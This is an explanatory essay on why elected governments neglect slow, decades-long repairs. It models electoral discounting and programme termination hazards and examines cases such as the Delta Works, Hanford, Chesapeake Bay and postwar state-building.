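Some governments try to exploit voters' short memories. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1975 that if voters judge a government by recent conditions, it has a reason to stimulate the economy before an election and deal with the inflation afterwards. Economists call the resulting pattern in taxes and spending a political budget cycle. Richard Nixon's landslide re-election in 1972 is a famous example. Critics blamed his policies for the high inflation that followed, according to *Study looks for reason, solutions for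 voters' short-term view of economic returns* (2014), a press report on Healy and Lenz's work. Healy and Lenz also link similar manoeuvres in Russia, Turkey and Mexico to later inflation and recession.

How common this is depends on the country. Brender and Drazen (2005), in *Political budget cycles in new versus established democracies*, found that deficits rise before elections in a large group of democracies taken together, but that the pattern disappears when new democracies are excluded. Akhmedov and Zhuravskaya (2004), in *Opportunistic Political Cycles*, found strong cycles in Russia's regions, where governments shifted spending towards direct payments to voters just before elections. The cycles were weaker where the press was freer and voters were better informed. Experienced, well-informed voters therefore seem able to prevent the crudest pre-election spending.

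An established democracy can neglect slow repair because the people in charge of it change so often. England had ten education secretaries between May 2010 and July 2024, all of them Conservatives. They lasted 17 months on average, and one lasted less than two days. At the average rate, a child who started school at five under a new curriculum would have had about nine education secretaries by eighteen.

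Accounting rules can also shorten the horizon. When the US Congress considers a bill, its budget office normally estimates the cost over ten years, which is the upper end of the electoral horizon. A programme that costs money for ten years and saves money for the next thirty appears in the estimate only as a cost. Legislators also design bills around the limit. Under Senate rules, a budget bill passed by the simplified procedure can't add to the deficit after the ten-year period, so the tax cuts of 2001 were written to expire at the end of 2010.

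### What a distant benefit is worth to a government that may lose

A simple model shows how much the risk of losing office could matter. Suppose a government wins each election with probability p and values a benefit that arrives one term later at a fraction d of its value today. Suppose also that it cares about a benefit only if it is still in office when the benefit arrives, perhaps because it wants the credit or the use of the money.

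A benefit one term away is then worth p × d of its full value. For a benefit two terms away, the government has to win twice and wait twice, so the value is (pd)². For a benefit n terms away, it is

value today = (pd)ⁿ

The table uses p = 0.6 and d = 0.9, and compares this government with a planner who is certain to stay in office. With four-year terms, a d of 0.9 means discounting by only about 2.6% a year.

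| Terms until the benefit | Years | Value to a government that may lose | Value to a planner sure of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 54% | 90% |
| 2 | 8 | 29% | 81% |
| 5 | 20 | 5% | 59% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.2% | 35% |

When a benefit is five terms away, the planner values it at 59% of its full worth and the government at about 5%. If a repair would return ten times its cost after twenty years, the planner would start immediately, but the government would value that return at less than half the cost.

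*The dynamics of public investment under persistent electoral advantage* (Azzimonti, 2015) offers one explanation of why a government might care about a benefit only while in office, even though schools and clean rivers remain when another party wins. In the model, two parties represent groups that want the government to buy different things. The party in power can spend tax money on what its own supporters want now, or invest it in infrastructure, which makes the economy larger and brings in more tax later. If the other party wins in the meantime, it will spend that extra tax on things the first party's supporters don't much value. So the first party invests less and spends more now, even though it is capable of thinking ahead.

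This implies that a party with a lasting electoral advantage should invest more, because it expects to still be in power when the money comes in. The problem should also get worse as the two groups disagree more, so slow repair is safest when both sides want what it produces. If both parties wanted the same things, neither would be worse off after losing an election, and the risk of defeat would not discourage investment.

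The 5% also depends on an assumption that is plainly false for most large parties, namely that a party which loses once never comes back. Suppose instead that there are two parties, and whichever is in office wins the next election with probability 0.6. The chance that today's government is in office n terms from now is

q = ½ + ½(2p − 1)ⁿ

After five terms this is almost exactly half. The party then values the benefit at 0.5 × 59%, or about 30%, which is six times the original figure. A party that expects to be around in twenty years looks much further ahead than a minister who expects to leave office in seventeen months.

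Concern for legacy raises the figure again. If the party values the benefit half as much when its opponents are in office, because its supporters still gain or because historians will judge it favorably, the value rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) × 59%, or about 44%. Nobody knows the true fraction, but zero is hard to reconcile with how politicians behave. Ronald Reagan could not stand for election again when his government signed the Montreal Protocol, and the basic model implies that he should have had no interest in ozone levels in 2066.

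With a few reasonable changes, the same model gives 5%, 30% or 44%. It is useful for showing what would have to be true for governments to neglect the future, but it can't show that they do.

### Governments that paid early

Pensions are a good place to look for governments that behaved better than the basic model predicts, because the costs and benefits of pension reform come decades apart and actuaries record both. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) compared pension decisions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, going back to Bismarck's law of 1889. He found that several governments had imposed costs early in exchange for much later gains.

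In 1997, Canada decided to raise pension contributions early so that later workers would pay less. Its actuaries expected that contributions to the national pension plan would otherwise have to rise from about 6% of covered earnings to more than 14% by 2030. The federal government and most of the provinces agreed to raise them to 9.9% by 2003 and invest the surplus. The Liberal government that made the change won the next election, in 2000.

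Jacobs and Matthews modelled the plan in their experiment on the American Social Security reforms of 1977 and 1983, which have a similar structure. In 1983, with the Social Security fund close to running out, Congress brought forward tax rises and let the fund build up a surplus for when a large generation would retire. Reagan signed the law and won 49 of 50 states the following year.

Politicians were also as cautious as the sceptics expect when they passed the same law. Reagan's government made workers pay more at once, but the rise in the retirement age from 65 to 67 didn't begin until 2000. Jacobs and Matthews note that Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both made pension cuts less politically risky by scheduling the deepest ones more than a decade ahead.

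Jacobs argues that governments make such investments when they feel secure enough to survive voters' anger at the next election, believe the investment will pay off, and have the institutional means to impose the cost on groups that would rather someone else paid. Even a government that plans far ahead will not invest if it expects the money to disappear.

Four rich countries and one policy can't show how often elected governments pay early for distant gains. Pensions are also an unusually favourable case, because actuaries can forecast fairly precisely what will happen if nobody acts, and almost every voter expects to grow old. A government that wanted to rebuild a neglected profession would have no such forecast, and far fewer voters would expect to benefit. Still, the four cases are enough to refute the claim that elected governments never pay early for distant gains. Whether later governments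 keep to these policies is a separate question.

### Whether autocrats look further ahead

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that some rulers who don't face honest elections can be patient. A ruler who expects to tax the same people for decades has a reason to make them richer, but if he expects to lose power next year, he has a reason to take what he can.

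In the basic model, how much an autocrat values a future benefit depends on p, his chance of surviving each four-year period. If p is 90%, he would value a benefit twenty years away at 35% of its full value, only slightly more than the 30% for a democratic party that expects to lose power and return. If p is 50%, he would value it at 2%, and he is less likely than a defeated party to return to power.

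The evidence fits Olson's argument reasonably well. Clague, Keefer, Knack and Olson (1996), in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, found that property was more secure under autocrats who had held power longer and in democracies that had lasted. But secure property is only an indirect sign of a long planning horizon, and autocrats who respect property may stay in power longer as a result.

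Some autocracies have made very long plans. In 1978, China began planting a belt of forest across its dry north, and it intends to continue until 2050. The plan covers 72 years, nearly as long as the expected recovery of the ozone layer, and has already outlasted several Chinese leaders. But it is harder to find out how well such programmes work, because autocrats have more control over the figures. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with satellite records of growth in night-time light and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy's own report of a successful repair warrants similar caution.

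## How long public programmes survive changes of government

China's forest belt has outlasted several leaders because each new one decided to continue it. New governments often find it easier to continue a programme than to stop it, because its staff, contractors and local supporters would fight its closure.

A country can finish a slow repair even if its governments undervalue late benefits. How likely it is to finish depends on how often governments drop the programmes they inherit.

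### The arithmetic of renewal

The termination hazard, h, is the chance per year that a government ends a running programme or strips it of its purpose. If h is the same every year, the probability that a programme survives for T years is

probability of survival = exp(−hT)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. For a repair that takes 40 years at a hazard of 2%, hT is 0.8 and the probability is 45%. At a hazard of 5% it is 14%.

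| Yearly hazard | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 40 years | Survives 79 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 45% | 21% |
| 5% | 61% | 37% | 14% | 2% |

The period in the last column is the time the Antarctic ozone layer needs to recover. A programme that must last that long has less than a 50% chance of surviving, even if governments end only 1% of such programmes each year.

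A 40-year programme spans ten four-year terms. At an annual hazard of 5%, each government renews it with a probability of 82%, so its chance of lasting all 40 years is 14%. To raise that chance to 45%, each government would have to renew it with a probability of 92%. Shortening the repair to 16 years would also give it a 45% chance at the original 5% hazard, but if the repair depends on training people, it may be impossible to shorten it that much with any budget.

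### What an interruption destroys

A later government may restart a repair programme that an earlier one ended. How much it has to redo depends on what the first attempt left behind. Builders can usually continue a half-built sea wall from where they stopped, even after ten years of neglect. But when a programme to train surgeons is interrupted, the trainees find other work and their teachers retire. This kind of progress is perishable, meaning that it decays when the programme is interrupted.

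If all progress is durable, an interruption only makes the repair late. If an interruption destroys everything, the country needs one unbroken run of T years, and it may need several attempts to get one. Each attempt succeeds with probability exp(−hT), so on average it takes exp(hT) attempts. An attempt lasts (1 − exp(−hT))/h years on average, because many end early. Multiplying the two gives

expected time to finish = (exp(hT) − 1)/h

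If a 40-year repair has to start over each time it is cancelled, an annual cancellation hazard of 5% means it will take about 128 years on average, over about 7.4 attempts averaging 17 years each. At a hazard of 2%, it will take about 61 years.

These figures optimistically assume that a new attempt begins as soon as the last one ends. If the country waits five years after every interruption, the 128 years become 160. The same gaps would lengthen a durable repair less, from 40 years to 50, because it would be interrupted twice on average and lose only the waiting time.

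Most repairs fall somewhere between the two extremes, and planners can sometimes choose where. They might divide the 40 years into four ten-year stages, each safe from later interruptions once it is finished. For example, surgeons who have qualified can practise even if the training programme is later interrupted, unlike students who are only halfway through.

| Yearly hazard | All progress lasts | Each ten-year stage lasts once finished | All progress is lost |
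|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 years | 42 years | 49 years |
| 2% | 40 years | 44 years | 61 years |
| 5% | 40 years | 52 years | 128 years |

At a hazard of 5%, dividing the work into stages saves 76 years on average, and it doesn't require politicians to be more patient. But stages that are useful on their own are hard to find. A training system that is four-tenths complete, for example, is not much use if it still lacks teachers.

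### How often governments end programmes

The calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of the hazard. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed every domestic programme that the US federal government created between 1971 and 2003, and recorded whether Congress ended it, restructured it or changed its budget. Endings and restructurings were common, although people had long assumed that government programmes almost never end.

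A guest interviewed by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, summarised their figures. In each of its first ten years, a programme had about a 1% chance of being terminated outright, and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or changing into something else. About 15% of programmes had ended within twenty years. A yearly risk of 1% would end about 10% of programmes in the first decade, so the yearly risk in the second decade must have been nearer 0.6%.

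Which of these figures applies to a repair depends on what the changes did. The repair survives if Congress merges a clean-up programme into a larger department that carries on the work, but it ends if Congress keeps the programme's name and spends the money on something else, even though no list of terminated programmes would include it. The hazard for a young American programme is therefore between 1% and 5% a year, which gives it a 67% chance of surviving 40 years at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

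Berry and colleagues found that a programme was most at risk of termination when the parties' strength in Congress differed substantially from what it had been when the programme began. A programme may therefore be quite safe for a decade and then in serious danger after one election. An average risk across all years would hide this change.

The risk of closure also changes with an agency's age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the risk does not simply fall over time, contrary to an old belief. They argue that politicians seldom close a brand-new agency because they need time to learn whether it is any good. Their model also predicts that agencies should be safer when the government is short of money, because closing an agency has its own costs. Politicians may need unusually long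 to judge a slow repair, since the results that would reassure them take decades to appear.

Laws seem to last about as long as programmes. *How long do policy changes matter?*, an author's summary of a study of US state referendums, puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years, with the yearly chance of it ending much lower after the first few decades. If that chance were constant, a 50-year half-life would mean about a 1.4% chance of ending each year and a 57% chance of lasting 40 years. But unlike a repair, which needs continued funding, a law can survive because nobody bothers to repeal it.

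If the hazard falls over time, the simple formula underestimates a programme's chance of survival. Suppose the hazard is 4.5% a year for the first ten years and 1% a year for the next thirty. The programme then has a 47% chance of lasting all forty years, compared with 17% if the hazard had stayed at 4.5%.

A programme doesn't necessarily become safer as it ages, though. If half of all programmes are never in danger and the other half face a hazard of 4% a year, the average hazard starts at 2%. After twenty years, more than half of the vulnerable programmes have ended, so the average among the survivors is about 1.2%, although no single programme has become safer. Someone starting a repair can't tell from these averages whether their programme will be one of the vulnerable ones.

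Governments also abandon work they began themselves. Williams (2017), in *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects*, built a database of more than 14,000 small projects run by local governments in Ghana, such as schools and latrines. He estimated that a third of the projects they start are never finished, and that these unfinished projects use up nearly a fifth of all local investment. The projects are popular with politicians and voters, so lack of support doesn't explain why they go unfinished.

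Williams attributes unfinished projects to the way groups of politicians make decisions, rather than to corruption. There is never enough money for everything, so one year a majority agrees to build a school in one village, and the next year a different majority prefers to start something in another. Nearly everyone would be better off if they could commit to finishing what they had begun. He found that better rules for handling the money can raise the completion rate.

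If a 40-year programme had a 1% chance of being abandoned each year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of being abandoned before it finished. A latrine in Ghana could face the same risk, though it takes far less time to build. So even a repair that fits within one government's term can be abandoned, and making it quicker won't protect it if politicians can reopen the decision in every budget.

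### Four efforts that governments kept going

Averages can't show how a particular programme survived. The Dutch Delta Works, the recovery of the ozone layer, the nuclear clean-up at Hanford and the restoration of Chesapeake Bay have all lasted decades, but they differ in who paid, who could have stopped the work, and when the public saw results.

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge broke through the sea defences of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The government appointed a commission within three weeks, and parliament passed a Delta Act that committed the country to closing most of the region's sea inlets. Builders finished the last large barrier, near Rotterdam, in 1997, by which time twelve prime ministers had held office since the flood.

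Dutch taxpayers paid for the Delta Works, including many who lived far from the coast. Parliament could have stopped the work at any time by changing the law, but people had strong reasons to want it finished. The first barrier, on the river Hollandse IJssel, began protecting a densely populated area in 1958. Each later dam protected the people behind it, and several carried roads that connected islands to the mainland. A government that stopped halfway would have left some villages exposed after others had been protected.

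Parliament changed the plan once. Engineers had meant to close the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal inlet, with a solid dam, but fishermen and environmentalists objected that this would destroy the inlet's shellfish and wildlife. In the 1970s the government switched to a barrier with gates that close only in storms, which cost much more and delayed completion until 1986. The programme survived because politicians could change an unpopular part without giving up the rest.

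Much of the cost of protecting the ozone layer fell on chemical companies, the manufacturers who used their products, and their customers. Richer countries also pay into a fund that helps poorer ones convert their factories. Any country can leave the Montreal Protocol with a year's notice, but leaving would have been expensive, because members agreed not to trade CFCs with non-members. No country has left, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

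The treaty also has a physical advantage that the other three efforts mostly lack. Once a factory has switched to other chemicals, a government has little reason to switch it back, and the atmosphere then recovers without further funding. Cheating is still possible. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. NASA and the US weather agency ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, although its size varies a lot from year to year with the weather.

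The Hanford site, in Washington state, made plutonium for American nuclear weapons until 1987. This work left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, many of which have leaked. In 1989 the US Department of Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency and the state signed an agreement to clean up the site in about thirty years. The site's treatment plant first turned tank waste into glass in October 2025. The part of the plant meant for the most radioactive waste is due to start in 2033.

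Federal taxpayers, most of whom live far from Hanford, pay for all this, mostly through money that Congress approves each year. The tank programme has survived, even though we would expect it to have ended in the 1990s if voters reward only what they can see. One reason is that the state can take the federal government to court. Washington State sued over missed deadlines in 2008 and won a court-supervised schedule. The clean-up also employs more than ten thousand people, and abandoning the leaking tanks would obviously endanger the nearby river.

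The work was still slow. Turning waste into glass is lasting progress, but the tanks kept ageing while the plant was delayed. Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, has an even longer schedule. In 2024 the National Audit Office reported that its clean-up was expected to last until 2125 and cost £136 billion.

### Surviving without finishing

Chesapeake Bay, on the Atlantic coast of the United States, suffers mainly from nitrogen and phosphorus that wash off farms and out of towns and sewage plants. Both feed algae, whose decay uses up the oxygen that fish and crabs need. According to the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Executive Council Approves Revised Watershed Agreement*, a council has guided the clean-up through voluntary agreements since 1983. Its members are the governors of six states, the mayor of Washington, D.C., the head of the EPA and the chair of a commission of state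 legislators.

The Chesapeake Bay programme has survived, with governments of both parties renewing it repeatedly, most recently on 2 December 2025. But the agreements of 1987, 2000 and 2014 all fell short of their central goal of cutting pollution significantly, according to The BayNet's *Chesapeake Bay leaders approve cleanup plan they call achievable* (2025). The newest agreement moves the deadline to 2040, 57 years after the first agreement. The Society of Environmental Journalists' news item *Decades Later, Big Gap Persists For Key Chesapeake Bay Pollution Goals* (2026) reports that the programme has missed all three of its nutrient deadlines.

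The states missed their latest deadline, in 2025, and WTOP's *Chesapeake Bay leaders set new cleanup goal for 2040* reports that they had realised three years earlier that they would. CoastTV's *Bay watershed meets sediment goal, extends pollution reduction timeline* gives the programme's estimates of their progress.

| Pollutant entering the bay each year | 2009 | 2025 | Target | Share of the planned cut achieved |
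|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen (million pounds) | 297.1 | 252.7 | 219.5 | 57% |
| Phosphorus (million pounds) | 16.8 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 90% |
| Sediment (billion pounds) | 18.8 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 100% |

Nitrogen fell by about 2.8 million pounds a year. At that rate, the states would reach the existing target around 2037, seven years after the extended 2030 deadline. Progress may well slow, because sewage plants provided 64% of the nitrogen cut and many of the cheapest improvements are already in place. Beth McGee, a scientist at the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, warned in WTOP's *EPA report* (2016) that the states had already picked much of the "low hanging fruit".

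As the remaining work shifts from sewage plants to farms, an interruption would also undo more of it. A city that has upgraded its sewage plant has good reason to keep running it, but a farmer who plants a winter crop to soak up leftover fertiliser has to plant it again every year, and may stop when the subsidy ends.

People often have to pay for work that benefits others. Pennsylvania has no bay shoreline, and McGee called the clean-up "a little bit of a harder sell" there because most Pennsylvanians never visit the bay. In 2016 she said the state was "certainly the farthest behind". CoastTV reported that Maryland, which surrounds the upper bay, had met its phosphorus and sediment goals by 2025 and nearly met its nitrogen goal. The partners agree on shared targets, but each controls only its own territory, so one reluctant state can delay the clean-up without leaving the programme.

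The bay has improved more than the missed deadlines suggest. WVTF's *Chesapeake Bay earns its best grade ever on annual report card* (2026) reports that the University of Maryland's yearly assessment gave the bay 56% for its condition in 2025, only a C-plus but the best score in four decades of data. Oxygen and nutrient levels improved the most, while the water became murkier and algae increased. A dry year helped, because less rain washes less pollution into the bay, but the programme's manager said that weather alone could not explain the long-term trend. Virginia's population has grown by more than three million since 1983, so without a clean-up the bay would probably be much worse.

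The agreed level of recovery may also be changing. Bill Dennison, one of the scientists who advise the programme, told The BayNet that he prefers "rehabilitation" to "restoration" because the future bay will have a warmer climate, microplastics and invasive blue catfish. If a programme lasts long enough, its original target can become unrealistic. Replacing that target may be sensible, but it also lets politicians announce a recovery that an earlier generation would have called a failure.

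| Effort | Who pays | Who could stop it | What people saw early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Works | Dutch taxpayers | Parliament, by changing the law | A working barrier five years after the flood |
| Ozone layer | Industry, its customers and richer countries | Any country for its own part, with a year's notice | New products without CFCs |
| Hanford tanks | US taxpayers | Congress, by refusing money | Hardly anything for 36 years |
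| Chesapeake Bay | States, cities, farmers and federal taxpayers | Each state for its own part | Cleaner sewage, later restored oyster reefs |

The Delta Works fit the idea that early results keep a programme alive, but Hanford shows that legal pressure and fear of an accident can sustain one without early results. The hazard formula treats a programme that survives for T years as finished, so it doesn't account for cases like the Chesapeake, where governments renew the programme every time but never give it enough money or authority to complete the work.

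### Devices that bind later governments

A government that wants its successors to finish a repair can try to make stopping harder, for example by putting money where later governments can't easily spend it on something else. The Netherlands has a Delta Fund for flood protection, budgeted more than a decade ahead, and West Germany used a separate fund to compensate people who had lost property in the war. A fund also helps reassure voters who doubt that the money will be spent on its intended purpose.

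But a fund's safety depends on the rules for spending it. In 1982 the US Congress decided to charge customers of nuclear power stations a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to pay for a permanent store for radioactive waste. It later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site. Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration dropped it in 2010. The fund holds more than $40 billion, but the United States still has no permanent store. The programme did not survive, even with the money set aside, because Congress had kept control of spending and had never won Nevada's support.

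Independent bodies protect a programme by moving daily decisions away from ministers. The Dutch have a Delta Commissioner, who proposes a flood-protection plan to the government every year and can say publicly when it falls behind. Such bodies also have expert staff who remember why the programme exists, which matters when ministers change often. But they can become attached to a plan that no longer makes sense. In 2025, Dennison compared changing the Chesapeake programme's course to "steering a battleship". Two years earlier, he and other scientists had urged the programme to shift its attention from the oxygen-starved deep channel to shallow water and shorelines, where more of the wildlife lives.

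Legal duties give outsiders a way to object when a government stops a programme. The Chesapeake clean-up allows an unusually direct comparison because it relies on several arrangements of different strength. The agreements between the states are voluntary, while the pollution limits are legally mandated, as members of Congress stressed in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Elfreth. An executive order from Barack Obama had also helped to coordinate the federal agencies.

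In the autumn of 2026, Donald Trump repealed the executive order. A president can do that with a signature, while removing the pollution limits would take a long legal process that states and environmental groups could challenge. *Chesapeake Bay Restoration Obstructed by Federal Policy Shift, Tribal Withdrawal* (Azhar, 2026) reported that the repeal, together with a breakdown in relations with seven Virginia tribes, had raised questions about the partnership's future. In November, however, federal regulators said they were not backing out (Willis, 2026, *After Trump order targeted Chesapeake Bay cleanup, feds say they remain committed*). It is too early to know whether they will keep that promise. The budget may be a better guide to federal support than either the order or the promise, and the administration had earlier proposed $92 million for the programme, the same as in each of the previous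 three years.

Treaties work in a similar way, except that foreign governments can also object. The Montreal Protocol also made membership more useful than leaving. This is probably a better safeguard than the notice period for withdrawal, because governments that gain from the treaty every year don't need to be patient to stay in it.

A programme is more likely to last if more than one body must agree to end it. Suppose a government has a 5% chance each year of wanting to end a programme. If it can act alone, the programme has a 13% chance of surviving 40 years. If a second body must agree, and independently has the same 5% chance of wanting to end it, both want to end it in only 0.25% of years, and the chance of surviving 40 years rises to 90%. In reality the two would often change their minds together, after the same recession or election, so the gain would be smaller. A second house of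 parliament controlled by the same party adds little protection, while a court or a state with its own interests can add a lot.

Visible benefits can help a programme survive changes of government without legally binding later governments. Since 2014, Maryland and Virginia have restored about 2,400 acres of oyster reef in 11 rivers and planted more than 7.5 billion oysters, according to WVTF. Voters can understand an oyster more easily than a modelled reduction in nitrogen. But politicians may then concentrate on the most visible results. The BayNet reports that 18 of the 31 outcomes in the 2014 Chesapeake agreement were achieved or on track, including the oyster reefs. The dozen or so that were far from complete included some of the most important for the bay's ecology, such as nutrient pollution and wetlands.

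All these devices make it harder for later governments to correct mistakes as well as to abandon good work. The Dutch government was able to save the Eastern Scheldt's wildlife because the Delta Act allowed it to change the design. A sensible compromise is to bind successors to the goal and a minimum level of spending, but let them choose the method. A government that wants to drop a programme can still present its decision as a change of method.

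### Why abandoned repairs are easy to overlook

The four efforts above are poor evidence of how often long programmes survive, because anyone looking for examples will find the ones that lasted. Most of the programmes that ended were too dull for people to remember. The Niskanen Center's guest made the same point about Social Security and the interstate highways, whose survival leads people to think that government programmes go on forever.

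Early research also missed short-lived agencies. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 US agencies that existed in 1923, or 85%, still existed in 1973. That implies that only about 0.3% ended each year, a third of the rate of outright termination among young federal programmes. But the sample could not include an agency that Congress created in 1930 and abolished in 1940. Kaufman also looked mainly at agencies inside cabinet departments, and David Lewis's *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality* (2002) pointed out that this could understate how often agencies end.

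The same bias affects advice about how to protect a programme. Suppose a hundred countries each start a 40-year repair with a dedicated fund, and the yearly hazard is 5%. About 14 will finish. A researcher who visits only those 14 will find a fund in every case and may conclude that funds guarantee success, although the other 86 countries had one too. The nuclear waste fund is valuable evidence because it is well designed and its programme still stopped.

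Berry and colleagues avoided the problem by following every programme from the year it began, including those that soon disappeared. Williams similarly counted Ghana's unfinished buildings along with its finished ones. Nobody seems to have done this for long repairs as a group, so the hazard for them has to be guessed from programmes that were mostly not repairs.

The guess could be wrong in either direction. Some programmes end because they have done their job or because they never worked, and counting those as failures overstates the risk that a worthwhile repair will be abandoned. But the available figures could also understate that risk, because they leave out repairs that governments considered and never started, perhaps because they expected their successors to give up. The figures also count the Chesapeake clean-up as a survivor, though it has missed every nutrient deadline it has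 set.

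## What postwar reconstruction programmes achieved, and how fast

Governments also often miss deadlines when they try to rebuild a country after a war. Builders can replace roads and power stations within a few years. Courts, tax offices and police forces take longer, because they depend on trained staff and on people's belief that officials will follow the rules. In *Lessons from National and International Responses*, part of its 2011 World Development Report on violence and weak states, the World Bank estimated that even the fastest countries had needed about a generation to rebuild such institutions.

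### Years to a threshold

The figures behind that conclusion came from Pritchett and de Weijer (2010), in *Fragile States*, a background paper for the report. They start from ratings in which experts score governments on matters such as corruption. Few countries had gone all the way from a failing state to a working one while anyone was rating them, so the method divides a distance by a speed:

years to threshold = (threshold rating − starting rating) / yearly gain

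Bureaucratic quality, for example, is scored from 0 to 4. The average fragile state scored 1, and the threshold for "good enough" was 2.5, about the level of Kenya or Malawi. Guyana, the fastest country to cross the threshold, rose from 0 to 3 between 1985 and 2009, or 0.125 points a year. At that speed, the average fragile state would need 12 years to gain the 1.5 points required. At the average speed of the 20 fastest improvers, about 0.075 points a year, it would need 20 years. At the average speed of developing countries that were not fragile, it would need 116 years.

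| What has to improve | Years at the speed of the 20 fastest | Years at the speed of the fastest country to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Military influence in politics | 17 | 10 |
| Bureaucratic quality | 20 | 12 |
| Corruption | 27 | 14 |
| Control of corruption (second set of ratings) | 27 | 16 |
| Government effectiveness | 36 | 13 |
| Rule of law | 41 | 17 |

The World Bank contrasted these figures with the three to five years that national leaders and donors usually allow. Even the fastest countries needed at least ten years, the upper limit of the electoral horizon. At the average speed of the 20 fastest, establishing the rule of law takes longer than the generational horizon.

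Before the 2010 earthquake, Haiti's government and its foreign partners were discussing new judges, a bigger police force, constitutional changes, tax reform and measures against corruption and drug trafficking. They meant to do all of this in 18 months, while also holding two elections. The World Bank noted that no country had ever completed so much change in that time.

Such haste can leave a country worse off than before. Pritchett and de Weijer compare a new institution to an injured leg, which may never heal properly if the patient walks on it too soon. The World Bank gives an example from customs offices in Kenya and Pakistan. As the official tariff rose to about 60%, officers collected more, but above that the rate they collected stopped rising. An importer facing a very high tariff can offer a large bribe and still save money, and a weak customs service can't stop its officers from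 taking it.

### How far to trust the figures

The middle column shows how long an average fragile state would take if it moved at the speed of the 20 fastest countries, although the World Bank describes it as the time those countries took. The ratings for the rule of law covered only 1996 to 2008, when the fastest countries gained about 0.5 points on average. A fragile state would need to gain 1.7 points, so 29 of the estimated 41 years are extrapolation. The figures of 17 and 20 years are better supported because the ratings behind them cover 24 years.

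Choosing the fastest 20 countries also makes progress look quicker than it was. Because all ratings contain errors, the countries with the largest gains will include some that the experts rated too harshly at the start or too generously at the end. Others were rebounding from a collapse. Iraq improved faster than any other country on one measure of regulation between 1996 and 2008, but its score only rose from disastrous to very bad.

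Starting points matter too. Portugal and South Korea were among the quickest, and both began with experienced civil services and far higher literacy than Haiti or the Democratic Republic of Congo have today, yet even South Korea took a generation. But most of the countries in the ratings were building institutions they had never had, so a country that had good courts twenty years ago and still has some of the judges might restore them in less time than the table shows.

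Expert ratings are also subjective, and a rater may give a country a good score simply because it is rich. *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2016) describes a test that doesn't depend on opinion. Researchers posted ten letters with false addresses to each of 159 countries, all of which are supposed to return such letters within 30 days under an international agreement. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within 90 days. Twenty-five countries, including Egypt and Ghana, returned none in that time. The differences between governments are therefore real and very large, although the experiment doesn't measure how quickly a bad post office can improve.

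### Capability that has stopped growing

Andrews and colleagues combined three sets of ratings into one scale of state capability, meaning how well a government carries out its policies. Zero is the lowest score any country had received, usually Somalia's, and 10 the highest, usually Singapore's. In 2012, only 8 of 102 developing countries scored above 6.5, just ahead of Uruguay. Most of the eight were very small or rich in oil. Of the 77 countries with weak or middling scores, 57 had got worse since 1996.

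Dividing distance by speed gives some absurd results. At its recent pace, Bangladesh would need 244 years to reach 6.5, and Uganda about 6,000. Andrews and colleagues rightly present these numbers as arithmetic rather than forecasts, since trends can reverse. They listed India among the countries in slow decline, so its waiting time was "forever". Nine years later, Pritchett (2025), in *Exits from the Four-lane Highway to National Development*, found that India had improved so much between 2012 and 2022 that the same pace would bring it to the level of rich countries by 2050. He called this his most surprising result. He used a somewhat different index, which may explain part of the change, but estimates that can shift from "forever" to 28 years are a poor guide to the distant future.

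The broader finding has held up better. Pritchett (2020) updated the work and found that most progress was still slow and very few countries were on course for high capability. His 2025 paper covers ratings up to 2022 and concentrates on Asia, where incomes have risen quickly. Bangladesh's income per person grew by about 4% a year from 1996, yet its capability rose by less than one point on a scale of 1 to 100. Capability fell in Sri Lanka, Nepal, Cambodia and Mongolia while their economies grew. By contrast, it rose by nearly 12 points in Indonesia and 8 in Viet Nam.

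One objection is that the raters reset the world average to zero every year, so a country that improves can seem to stand still if others improve too. Pritchett replies that another set of ratings, without this yearly reset, also shows no overall progress.

He explains the slowness by treating institutions as something that accumulates, like savings. They rest on habits and expectations as well as laws, and a government can change laws much faster than habits. Revolutions are an exception, but they often destroy old institutions long before new ones work. Myanmar's capability rose enormously between 2004 and 2018, but this did not prevent a steep fall by 2022, the year after the army seized power.

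### What five programmes left behind

Ratings of this kind go back only to the 1980s and don't show what happens when outside support stops, but older programmes do. The five below differ in almost every way, including whether they restored something or created it for the first time.

| Programme | Main aim | Length of support | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan | Production and trade in Western Europe | Under 4 years | Growth continued |
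| West German burden-sharing levy | Compensation for property lost in the war | About 30 years | Recipients kept the compensation |
| US Reconstruction | New governments and equal rights in the South | 12 years | Black citizens lost the vote for generations |
| German unification | Eastern living standards level with the west | 35 years, some of it continuing | Incomes still unequal |
| Afghanistan | A stable, democratic state | 20 years | The state collapsed |

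Longer support did not reliably produce more lasting results. The Marshall Plan was the shortest programme and is the most famous success, while the Afghan state fell after twenty years of support. Five cases are too few to show why, but the countries that recovered fastest had kept most of their skilled people and working institutions, so money could supply much of what they lacked.

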